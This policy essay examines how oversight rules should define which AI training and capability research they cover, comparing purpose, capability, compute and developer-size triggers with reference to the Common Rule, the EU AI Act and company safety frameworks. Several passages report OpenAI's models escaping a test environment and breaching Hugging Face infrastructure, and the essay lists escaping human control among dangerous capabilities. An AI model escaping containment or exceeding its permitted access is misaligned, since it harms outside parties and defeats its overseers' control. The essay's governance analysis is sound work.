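# Which AI training and capability research should come under oversight

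## What a scope rule is and who applies it

Oversight of AI research means that someone outside a project checks it for danger. The overseer may be a government agency, a funder, a university committee or an outside evaluator. No overseer can check everything, so each needs a scope rule, which defines the work it covers. Existing scope rules differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares US state and international rules for the most advanced AI and finds that they use similar methods of governing but cover different things.

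Suppose a reviewer has to decide which of two projects needs review. A company plans to train a new general-purpose model, the kind that writes, codes and answers questions, on fifty thousand specialised chips for three months. A university lab plans to try a new training method on a small model, using eight chips for a week. The company's run will use about 80,000 times as much computation, but it may be fairly routine, applying last year's method at a larger scale. If the lab's method works, anyone who reads the paper could build a stronger model for less money.

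A scope rule is the part of a law, policy or funding condition that determines which research comes under oversight. It has a trigger, a fact that brings a project, a model or a developer into scope. The trigger is often a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk the rule is meant to address. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the law uses proxies all the time. For instance, American law gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, an example that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The assets stand in for the damage that would follow if the bank failed.

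Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, describes two ways a rule's scope can be wrong. A rule is over-inclusive if it catches cases that its own objective gives no reason to regulate. For example, a rule that covers every experiment with a new training method will catch the university lab along with many harmless student projects. A rule is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should have caught, so one that covers only very large runs will miss the lab even if its method turns out to matter. Schuett also says a legal definition should be precise and practicable, so that people can easily tell, from information they normally have, whether a case falls under it. This is hard because the facts that are easy to check are rarely the ones that make a project dangerous.

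### Training, capability research and internal use

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns a broad base of patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they can refine the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning), or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Post-training has usually needed much less computation than pre-training, but since early 2025 more of the gains in ability have come from it, and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them.

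Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which here means a count of operations, not operations per second. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the company's run comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the lab's to about 2 × 10^21.

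Drafters still have to decide which operations count toward the total. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House, would count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees in July 2026.

The meaning of "frontier model" is less settled. In ordinary use it means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a highly capable model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The House bill defines it by training compute. A model can meet one of these definitions and not another, so anyone who uses the term in a rule is also choosing which models the rule covers.

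Capability research is work meant to make AI systems more capable, and much of it is far smaller than a full training run. The lab's project is capability research, and so are the trial runs the company makes before it commits its fifty thousand chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and acknowledge that smaller experimental runs may come before it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

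The Commission made a related choice when it set the amount of compute above which a model normally counts as general-purpose. Its draft list of reference models included several small ones from academic groups and research non-profits. It decided that these were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover and changed the figure, so on its view university labs are deliberately left out of scope.

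Internal use is a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it. For example, a company can use a new model for its own coding and research while no customer has access. Outsiders can be harmed even when no customer misuses a product. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, though this was a test and not ordinary internal use.

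### Who applies the rule

A single reviewer for both projects is a simplification. In practice, the company and the lab would mostly answer to different bodies with different powers over them.

A regulator acts under a statute and can bind people who never agreed to its terms. The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Those duties apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission can place a model in the Act's strictest tier on its own initiative, and can fine a provider that fails to give it a required notification.

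A funder has narrower authority. It can refuse to pay for an experiment or require review as a condition of the grant, but it can't restrict a company that spends its own money. An institutional board, such as a university committee, has authority over the people who work at the institution. It can see a proposal before the experiment starts, which few regulators can, but it has no authority over the same experiment at a private company.

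Outside evaluators work by agreement with the developer, and the agreement sets their scope. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. A separate review by METR (2026) covered only one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause catastrophe by automating research. These evaluators may see more than a regulator does, but they see only what the company has agreed to show. The House bill would combine the two arrangements by having the Commerce Department license outside organisations to assess the very largest developers.

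Before any of these bodies gets involved, the developer usually has to decide whether the rule applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may do very little if the regulated party alone decides whether it is in scope, and they cite an earlier New York policy on AI as an example. An agency that hears nothing from a company cannot easily tell whether the company is exempt or is ignoring the rule.

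### When the decision can come

At the proposal stage, the reviewer has a plan but no model to examine. The reviewer can learn what the researchers are trying to do, who they are, what they will spend and roughly how much compute they will use. For the university lab, this may be the only useful time for a review, since the experiment lasts a week and the result then goes into a paper.

When a large training run starts, the developer has also firmly committed chips and money. Because developers must allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. If the estimate passes the Act's limit of 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer can still argue that its model should be exempt from the strictest tier, if necessary using forecasts of how the model will score on standard tests. The House bill would likewise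 cover a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

Such forecasts have some basis. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance depends on the resources put into training it, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) credits them with letting regulators roughly predict what kind of advance a new model will be. The paper adds that this worked when scale was the main driver of ability. Even then, the predictions were about general performance, which does not settle whether a model will give real help with a biological weapon.

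The reviewer may know little more once the run is under way. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to determine.

Once training ends, testers can examine an actual model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from LawAI, concludes that a scope rule based on what a model can do can therefore govern release, but can hardly govern the training that came before. Training also has no clear end, since a developer can go on fine-tuning for months. The Commission therefore treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life.

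Internal use is another decision point, when test results are available but the model has no outside users yet. Under the House bill, large developers would have to publish how they use their risk assessments to decide whether to use a model internally and whether to deploy it. Release is the last decision point, and only afterwards can anyone count the users or see what they do with the model. By then the reviewer has more information than at any earlier point but less ability to change the outcome, especially if the developer has let the public download the model.

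### What matters and what can be measured

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at the request of California's governor, give the fullest account of why scope rules are compromises. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold applies at a single point. A training run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is about as dangerous as one of 10^26, yet a threshold of 10^26 treats them differently. A threshold also has to use something measurable, even when the risk itself can't be fully measured. Whoever drafts the rule therefore has to compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

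The LawAI paper on definitions describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Rules based on such indirect measures easily drift from their purpose, in part because people change their behavior in response. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any compute threshold to give developers a reason to keep their models just below it.

Bommasani and colleagues sort the available quantities into four families:

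- properties of the developer, such as head count
- costs, including training compute
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws
- impact, such as the number of commercial users

The default advice is to match what a scope rule measures to the rule's aim. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can use a company's head count or revenue, and one that fears misuse of a particular AI ability should use test results for that ability.

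The drafter of a scope rule also has to consider when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Compute is known early, since developers estimate it for their own budgets before training starts, but an outsider may need to monitor the developer's computing resources to check it. Test results come late, and people disagree about which tests to trust, though another laboratory may be able to repeat them.

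Bommasani and colleagues are wary of ordinary measures of company size, and would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. They find test results and observed impact more promising, though not yet practical everywhere, and they want regulators to be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. These preferences are sensible for the duties they mainly considered, such as disclosure and incident reporting, but fit less well with oversight of training and research, because test results and observed impact become available only after the work is done.

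People take four positions on this problem. Scope by purpose covers work based on what the people doing it are trying to achieve or how they intend the result to be used. Scope by capability covers a model once it can do something dangerous enough, or once its developer expects it to. Scope by training compute covers a model once its training uses more than a set number of operations. Scope by developer size covers a company once its revenue or AI spending is large enough.

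Drafters can combine these positions. Anthropic's (2026) proposed legal framework would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and add revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Such a combination would still miss the university lab, which has little money and, when it files its proposal, no model to test. Of the four, only scope by purpose has an obvious way to cover the lab.

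## The case for scope by purpose

Scope by purpose is attractive in practice because the purpose that triggers oversight is already known when the university lab files its proposal, and because nobody has to update a numerical threshold as chips get cheaper or training methods improve.

Purpose also separates cases that look the same on every technical measure. Suppose one team trains a model to find flaws in software so it can repair them, and another trains the same model, on the same data and chips, to break into hospital networks. A rule that uses only compute or test scores has to cover both teams or neither, so it will either burden the team repairing software or miss the one attacking hospitals.

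People who do basic research on why a training method works often can't say what it will be good for, so a reviewer would mostly be guessing at its eventual uses. Most of this work will never hurt anyone, and reviewing all of it would slow down many projects to catch a few harmful ones. *Recital 25*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, also cites respect for the freedom of science as a reason of principle to keep research out of scope. On this view, research should stay free until somebody uses the result, because before then there is no particular person to hold responsible and no particular harm to prevent.

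### Governing uses and leaving models alone

Supporters of use-based regulation go further and want the law to govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. They argue that harm depends on the setting. A model that ranks documents is harmless when it sorts library search results, but much less so when it ranks job applicants. The employer knows how the model is being used, while the developer usually doesn't. Existing laws on discrimination, fraud and medical devices already cover many of the harmful uses, and the regulators who enforce them know the field. If developers had duties for every possible use, they would have to foresee all of them, which small developers could hardly afford to attempt.

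The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. Its "high-risk" tier is largely a list of uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes scoring exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among its examples. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on the tier, which make the provider's intended purpose decisive. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that a standalone system can be high-risk only if it is intended for a listed use, and that such a system is in scope even if nobody has used it yet.

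It is too early to know how well the list works, since the duties for listed uses start only in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028. But EU lawmakers have already found that a list of uses wasn't enough. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the law regulates by capability. A general-purpose model is hard to place on a list of uses because it has no single intended use. The listed areas, which include employment, policing and border control, also leave out AI research, so the list doesn't cover a company's use of a model to help build the model's successor.

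### The Common Rule and the line between research and practice

The main biomedical example of scope by purpose is the Common Rule, the US policy that protects people who take part in research (45 CFR 46). It covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Institutional review boards (IRBs), mostly university committees, carry out the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so the same activity can be research or not, depending on its aim.

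The CITI Program (2019), which trains researchers in these rules, illustrates this with a library that studies whether it is meeting a university department's needs. The study may well be systematic, but it isn't research, because the staff want to improve service to their own patrons rather than add to what is known about libraries in general. Presenting the results at a conference wouldn't make it research, because the classification depends on the project's intent and not on publication.

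The line between research and practice goes back to the Belmont Report, which a national commission completed in 1978 and the government published in 1979. Congress had told the commission to consider, among other things, the boundary between research and "the accepted and routine practice of medicine", according to HHS's *The Belmont Report*. The commission defined practice as interventions designed solely to help an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to generalizable knowledge. A surgeon who tries a new procedure on one patient isn't doing research just because it is new, but an activity with any element of research should go to review. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model" because it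 treats research and practice as separate categories.

There was a good reason to base oversight of medical research on purpose. A doctor treats a patient to help that patient, while a research subject may take on risk for the benefit of other people. The investigator's aim creates the conflict of interest that the rule exists to control, so purpose is closely tied to the danger. Most of the danger in AI research is to outsiders, and it's much less clear that their risk depends on whether a developer wants knowledge or a product.

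The Common Rule then narrows its scope in several steps. Research needs review only if it involves a human subject. UT Tyler's *Key Definitions*, the university's guide for its researchers, lists two ways a living person can qualify as one. The first is that an investigator obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses the information or samples. The second is that an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that can identify the person.

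The rule also names four kinds of activity that it deems not to be research at all:

- scholarly and journalistic work about particular people, such as biography and oral history
- public health surveillance
- the collection of information or samples for criminal justice
- operations in support of intelligence, defence or other national security missions

Finally, eight categories of human-subjects research are exempt from most of the requirements, though some still need a limited review. They cover research on ordinary teaching methods in schools; tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour; harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults; and some re-use of existing data or samples. The rest are federal studies of public programmes, taste tests of food, and two categories for storing and re-using identifiable material with the person's broad consent. Most of these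 exemptions have conditions. A survey, for instance, may lose its exemption if the answers could identify people and harm them. So even the Common Rule uses purpose only to decide which projects it covers, and relies on a rough judgment of risk to decide how much review each one receives.

### Three AI projects under the definition

The company's training run on fifty thousand chips is systematic, and its engineers will learn a great deal from it. But they are designing it to produce a model the company can sell, which puts it in the same position as the library's study. Writing a technical report at the end wouldn't change this. The run would probably also fail the human-subject test. Living people wrote much of the training text, but public web pages are not usually private information. Training on customers' private conversations might meet that part of the definition, but the commercial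 aim would still exclude the project.

The university lab's work on a new training method is research, because the lab aims to learn something general and publish it. But the lab trains a small model on public text and doesn't experiment on people, so the review board has nothing to review, whatever other developers later do with the method.

Now suppose the university recruits a hundred volunteers with no biology training, gives half of them access to an AI model, and measures whether that half plans a laboratory procedure better than the other half. This is research with human subjects, so the board will examine consent, privacy and the volunteers' safety. It won't examine what a terrorist might learn from the results, because under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as research risks.

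So only one of these projects gets a review, and it makes no model more capable. This isn't a flaw in the Common Rule, which was never meant to protect the public from discoveries. A drafter could cover the university lab by keeping the purpose test and dropping the human-subject requirement. But that would also cover nearly every other machine-learning paper from a university, and it would still leave out the company. Boards would also differ on which projects to cover because, as UT Tyler notes, each board decides for itself what "generalizable" means.

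### Facebook's experiment on its users

In 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users that looked very much like research, though the company ran it for its own reasons. It lasted one week in January 2012, according to Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback*. Facebook hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another, and compared each with a control group whose feeds lost posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. *Emotional Contagion*, a chapter of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the effects as slight. For instance, people who saw less negativity used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

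The main complaints, according to the same chapter, were that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that nobody outside the company had carried out a meaningful ethical review. Kramer worked at Facebook, but Guillory and Hancock had done their part at Cornell University, which has a review board. The authors told the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes and that Cornell's board had therefore decided it fell outside the university's programme for protecting research subjects. The journal repeated this explanation in its *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2014). The paper's editor, Susan Fiske, had given Retraction Watch a somewhat different account, saying that the authors' letter claimed Cornell had approved work on a "pre-existing dataset". On either account, nobody at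 Cornell reviewed the decision to alter the feeds.

The journal didn't retract the paper. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule didn't prevent their use in the paper (Live Science, *Journal Addresses Uproar Over Facebook Emotion Study*). Verma was still concerned that Facebook's methods may not have fully respected informed consent, including the chance to opt out.

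Two gaps kept the experiment out of review. Facebook was a private company spending its own money, and its stated purpose was internal. Congress could close the first gap by extending the Common Rule to private companies. But a company could still say that it had run an experiment to improve its product, and under the definition it would often be right. AI developers run many of their experiments for a similar reason, to decide how to build the next model. A supporter of scope by purpose could fairly answer that the Common Rule has the wrong list of purposes, and that a rule for AI could include product development. That would mean giving up the idea that commercial practice needs less scrutiny than science, and it made no difference to the 689,003 users whether Facebook wanted a better product or a published paper.

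### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

Seeking general knowledge brings a project under the Common Rule but can keep it outside the scope of the AI Act.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the two exclusions as they now stand. Article 2(6) excludes an AI system or model, along with its output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone specifically built it and brought it into use. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except testing in real-world conditions. Excluded work must still comply with other EU law.

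According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Act's first revision, a regulation of 8 July 2026 called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one but left paragraphs 6 and 8 unchanged. The Parliament's October briefing lists no other amending law.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) concludes that the exclusion in Article 2(6) is narrow for general-purpose models. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that a model qualifies only if its developer built it for science and uses it for nothing else. A company's main model, which it also sells or uses for office work, wouldn't qualify just because some of its staff do research with it.

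Recital 25 of the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. Applied to AI, this distinction would make the study of "model organisms" scientific. These are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the failure under controlled conditions. Work on better reinforcement learning or more efficient use of chips would be product-oriented.

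Pistillo doubts that either half of the REACH test, scale or purpose, transfers well to AI. Scale is a poor sign of purpose, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but isn't product development. Purpose alone is unclear, because a general method from pure research may end up in the next generation of commercial models. The university lab's work, for example, is scientific by any ordinary standard, but its most important effect may be on products that other people build.

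The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends more on timing than on aim. It covers the period before a model enters service, though Pistillo finds it unclear whether this includes experiments, pre-training and post-training or only some of them. If the company plans to release the model, it can't treat the training run as unregulated until launch. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks during development, and the duty to notify the Commission of a very large run also applies before release. If the company trained an identical model purely as an experiment, and never sold it or put it into service, the exclusion would probably hold.

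It is less clear whether the Act covers a company's internal use of a model. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use". Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo treats the question as open but argues from these provisions that internal use ends the exclusion, so the Act would cover a company that uses an unreleased model to write its code. In *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, Bird & Bird calls the recital's provision a "legal fiction" and regrets that the Commission's guidelines quote it without explaining its limits.

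Researchers and companies have noticed these uncertainties. The Commission planned a series of guidelines on the Act for 2026, and stakeholders had also asked it to clarify the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* highlights the undefined phrase "real-world conditions". AI researchers often test systems on live data, and until the phrase is defined, a careful university may give up legitimate work while a less careful company may find a way around the rule.

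### Declared purposes, changed purposes and accidents

The obvious objection to scope by purpose is that people declare their own purposes. Anyone who wants to avoid review has a reason to describe a project as whatever the rule exempts, such as basic science or routine product improvement.

Defenders can answer that regulators don't have to accept whatever a company tells them about a system's purpose. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so a company that advertises a tool for sorting CVs can't credibly tell a regulator that it is for something else. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines also treat several systems that jointly influence one decision as a single system, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

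Data protection law offers a way to test claims that a project is research. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) lists six factors that the European Data Protection Board uses to decide whether work is scientific research: a methodical approach, ethical standards, results that others can verify, researchers who work independently, an aim of adding to society's knowledge, and some scientific novelty. A project with all six is presumed to qualify. If any is missing, the organisation has to justify its claim.

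These replies work well for products, because a seller must tell customers what the product does. They are weaker for capability research inside a company, where there are no customers and few outsiders see the documents. The six factors can also give odd results if a drafter applies them to dangerous AI research, because they measure how scientific the work is, which doesn't show whether it is safe. A lab that openly publishes a powerful new training method would pass easily, while a company that keeps the same method secret might fail on verifiability.

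Purposes can also change after a reviewer has approved them or decided that no review was needed. The usual solution is to apply the rule again when the purpose changes, as the AI Act does in several places. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation that starts using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can take on the full duties of a provider, even if it developed nothing itself. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so its drafters didn't expect everyone to keep to the stated purpose.

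Waiting to oversee research until someone puts it to use works when the change of purpose is a visible act by someone within the law's reach, such as an employer that starts to screen applicants with a chatbot. It works much less well once a method has been published or a model is free to download. The person who changes the purpose may then be a criminal or live in another country, and oversight comes too late for the original researchers, who could have taken precautions but were never in scope.

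Accidents are the hardest case for scope by purpose, because they can happen whatever the researchers intend. OpenAI was trying to measure its models' hacking ability in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A rule that exempts research with good aims, or safety work in particular, would exempt an experiment like that one.

One reply is that other law still applies under Article 2(8), and a company that damages someone else's computers may have to pay for it. But liability comes after the damage, and oversight is meant to check research beforehand. A better reply is to exempt research only if it takes place under controlled conditions, as REACH does for chemicals. European guidance on REACH calls for measures to limit people's exposure to the substance, and an AI rule could similarly require a sealed test environment. This would probably prevent some accidents. But whether a project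 needs review would then depend on containment instead of the researchers' aims, which is a step towards the rules for pathogen research that are based on what an experiment can reasonably be expected to produce.

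## The case for scope by capability

Scope by capability covers any model that has specified dangerous abilities, no matter who built it, why, or how large it is. The main candidates for these abilities are helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, escaping human control and automating AI research. Such a rule would have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face, regardless of what OpenAI hoped to learn from its test.

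The harm an AI model can cause depends on its capabilities. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software puts the hospital at risk even if the developer built it to write spreadsheets, while a model that can't find them is little use to an attacker. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI by capability because, they argue, capabilities relate more directly to risk than computing power or research spending do.

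A capability rule also works better for models of unusual size. A small model trained on biological data might be cheap to train and still give real help with a weapon, while an enormous weather model might threaten nobody. The rule also remains useful as training takes less compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A law that defined its scope by capability instead of compute wouldn't need to be amended in response.

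Finally, defining scope by capability can match a developer's duties to the dangers its model poses. Anthropic built its 2023 safety policy on "if-then" commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. Under such a rule, a developer whose model is good at biology and poor at hacking needs only the biological safeguards. A developer whose model passes no threshold can carry on as before, though it has to test the model to find that out.

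### How to build a capability threshold

A capability threshold turns concern about a threat into something a tester can check. To write one, a drafter needs a threat scenario, an ability that would make the scenario more likely, a test for that ability, and a cut-off on the test.

A hypothetical drafter setting a threshold for biological weapons might start with a scenario in which someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience tries to grow and spread a known virus. The drafter thinks such people mostly fail because they can't work out why an experiment has gone wrong, so the ability of concern is laboratory troubleshooting. To test a model for it, a hundred volunteers attempt a harmless task with similar steps, half of them with the model's help. The drafter sets the cut-off at twice the success rate of the volunteers without help.

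Any of these steps can go wrong. If real attackers mostly fail because they can't obtain the virus, a model could pass the cut-off without making an attack much likelier, and the rule would cover too much. If the harmless task leaves out the step where the model helps most, the rule would cover too little. Even a perfect test can't establish that doubling is the right cut-off, since that depends on how much extra risk the public should accept.

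AI companies have published thresholds of this kind to govern their own work. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and updated it in May. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated research. When a model reaches the weapons thresholds, Anthropic commits to a minimum set of protections, including filters on the model's use, access controls and security controls. The October 2024 version set the weapons cut-off at a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

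OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattack, "High" and "Critical". The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* quotes the wording as of January 2026. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Both criteria address a scenario in which a single actor could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

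In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had judged to be at this level. The framework's wording may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost as the team. This threshold is more concrete than "significant help" because the company knows what its teams do and what they cost.

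These cut-offs are still mostly defined in words, which informed people can interpret differently. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. In October 2024, few people would have had to decide whether a real company had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR has since concluded from a METR investigation of Anthropic that the company already seems to have crossed it, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Further measurement can't settle whether 1.3 times would count as dramatic, because that depends on what the word means.

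### Absolute and relative thresholds

The companies' thresholds are absolute, since each describes a fixed ability that a model either has or doesn't. A relative threshold compares a model with other models. Brundage and colleagues use one when they define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of tests. They chose this threshold because people understand the most capable systems least, since those systems are new. They include systems as well as models because a developer can make a model much more capable by adding tools or other software around it.

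The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how such a threshold could work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score. According to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch had earlier measured an upward trend of about 14 points a year. On that trend, the best model of November 2025 would have scored about 160. A rule with a one-year lag would use that score as its threshold, so it would cover a model that scores 165 now but not one that scores 155.

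The subtraction works only if progress kept to the trend. If the record had instead risen by 28 points over the year, the best model of November 2025 would have scored 146, and a regulator who still used 160 would wrongly exempt a model at 150. METR's estimate of doubled progress makes this a real concern. But that estimate counts Anthropic's unreleased models, and Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump.

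A regulator can avoid this error by looking up the actual record from a year earlier, but faster progress still changes what the rule covers. The table starts from a record of 174 and a cut-off of 160, and compares two scenarios, one in which progress stays at 14 points a year and one in which that rate doubles from November 2026.

| | Record at 14 a year | Cut-off | Record at 28 a year | Cut-off |
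|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 174 | 160 | 174 | 160 |
| November 2027 | 188 | 174 | 202 | 174 |
| November 2028 | 202 | 188 | 230 | 202 |

In November 2027 the cut-off is the same either way, but faster progress doubles the range of scores above it. The rule might then cover many more models, or the same few companies with their scores spread further apart. A year later, faster progress has raised the cut-off to 202. A model that scores 195 would now be out of scope, though it would still be in scope under steady progress and would be just as useful to an attacker as before. Brundage and colleagues note that a slowdown has the opposite effect and could leave very few systems in scope.

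A relative rule also has to specify whose models count towards the record. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. 机器之心 reports that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on it and an unreleased model from November 2026 scores 186.3. If unreleased models count, other developers can't work out the cut-off, and each secret advance raises it and may take some of those developers out of scope. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a definition that avoids this problem. Brundage and colleagues report that it covers a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, so the comparison is with products that outsiders can test.

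For misuse, an absolute threshold seems the better choice, because the danger of a model that can help make a weapon doesn't fall when a better model appears. A relative threshold is more useful for deciding which models need a close look when nobody yet knows what they can do. But it can miss specialised systems, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge might be dangerous despite poor scores on general tests. They suggest that a rule could have several triggers, one for general ability and others for particular risks, any of which would bring a model under oversight.

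### High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a relative threshold. Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the strictest tier, models with "systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

This definition has no equivalent of the one-year lag. On a strict reading, it would cover only the few models at the top and drop each one once a better one came out. On a looser reading, "the most advanced" could include a dozen models. Article 51 says that evaluators should use appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, but it doesn't name a test or a score. The most definite part is a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, so in practice a capability rule relies heavily on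 compute.

The Commission can also place a model in this tier itself, sometimes after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
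- the training compute, or related measures such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
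- the number of registered end-users

Only the fifth item directly measures what a model can do. The first three describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how many people use it. The list also doesn't weight the items or specify how many a model must meet.

The breadth is useful because the Commission could designate a model that used little compute but did very well on tests, such as a specialised general-purpose model that can design biological sequences. But a developer that trains a model with less than 10^25 FLOP can't tell from the list alone whether the Commission will designate it. Schuett's requirement of precision was meant to prevent this sort of uncertainty.

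### Thresholds with conditions and a ban on superintelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The article summarises the last of five principles for American legislation that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Under this principle, which concerns the pace of the most advanced AI, the government could block a model's training or deployment if the model passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no values.

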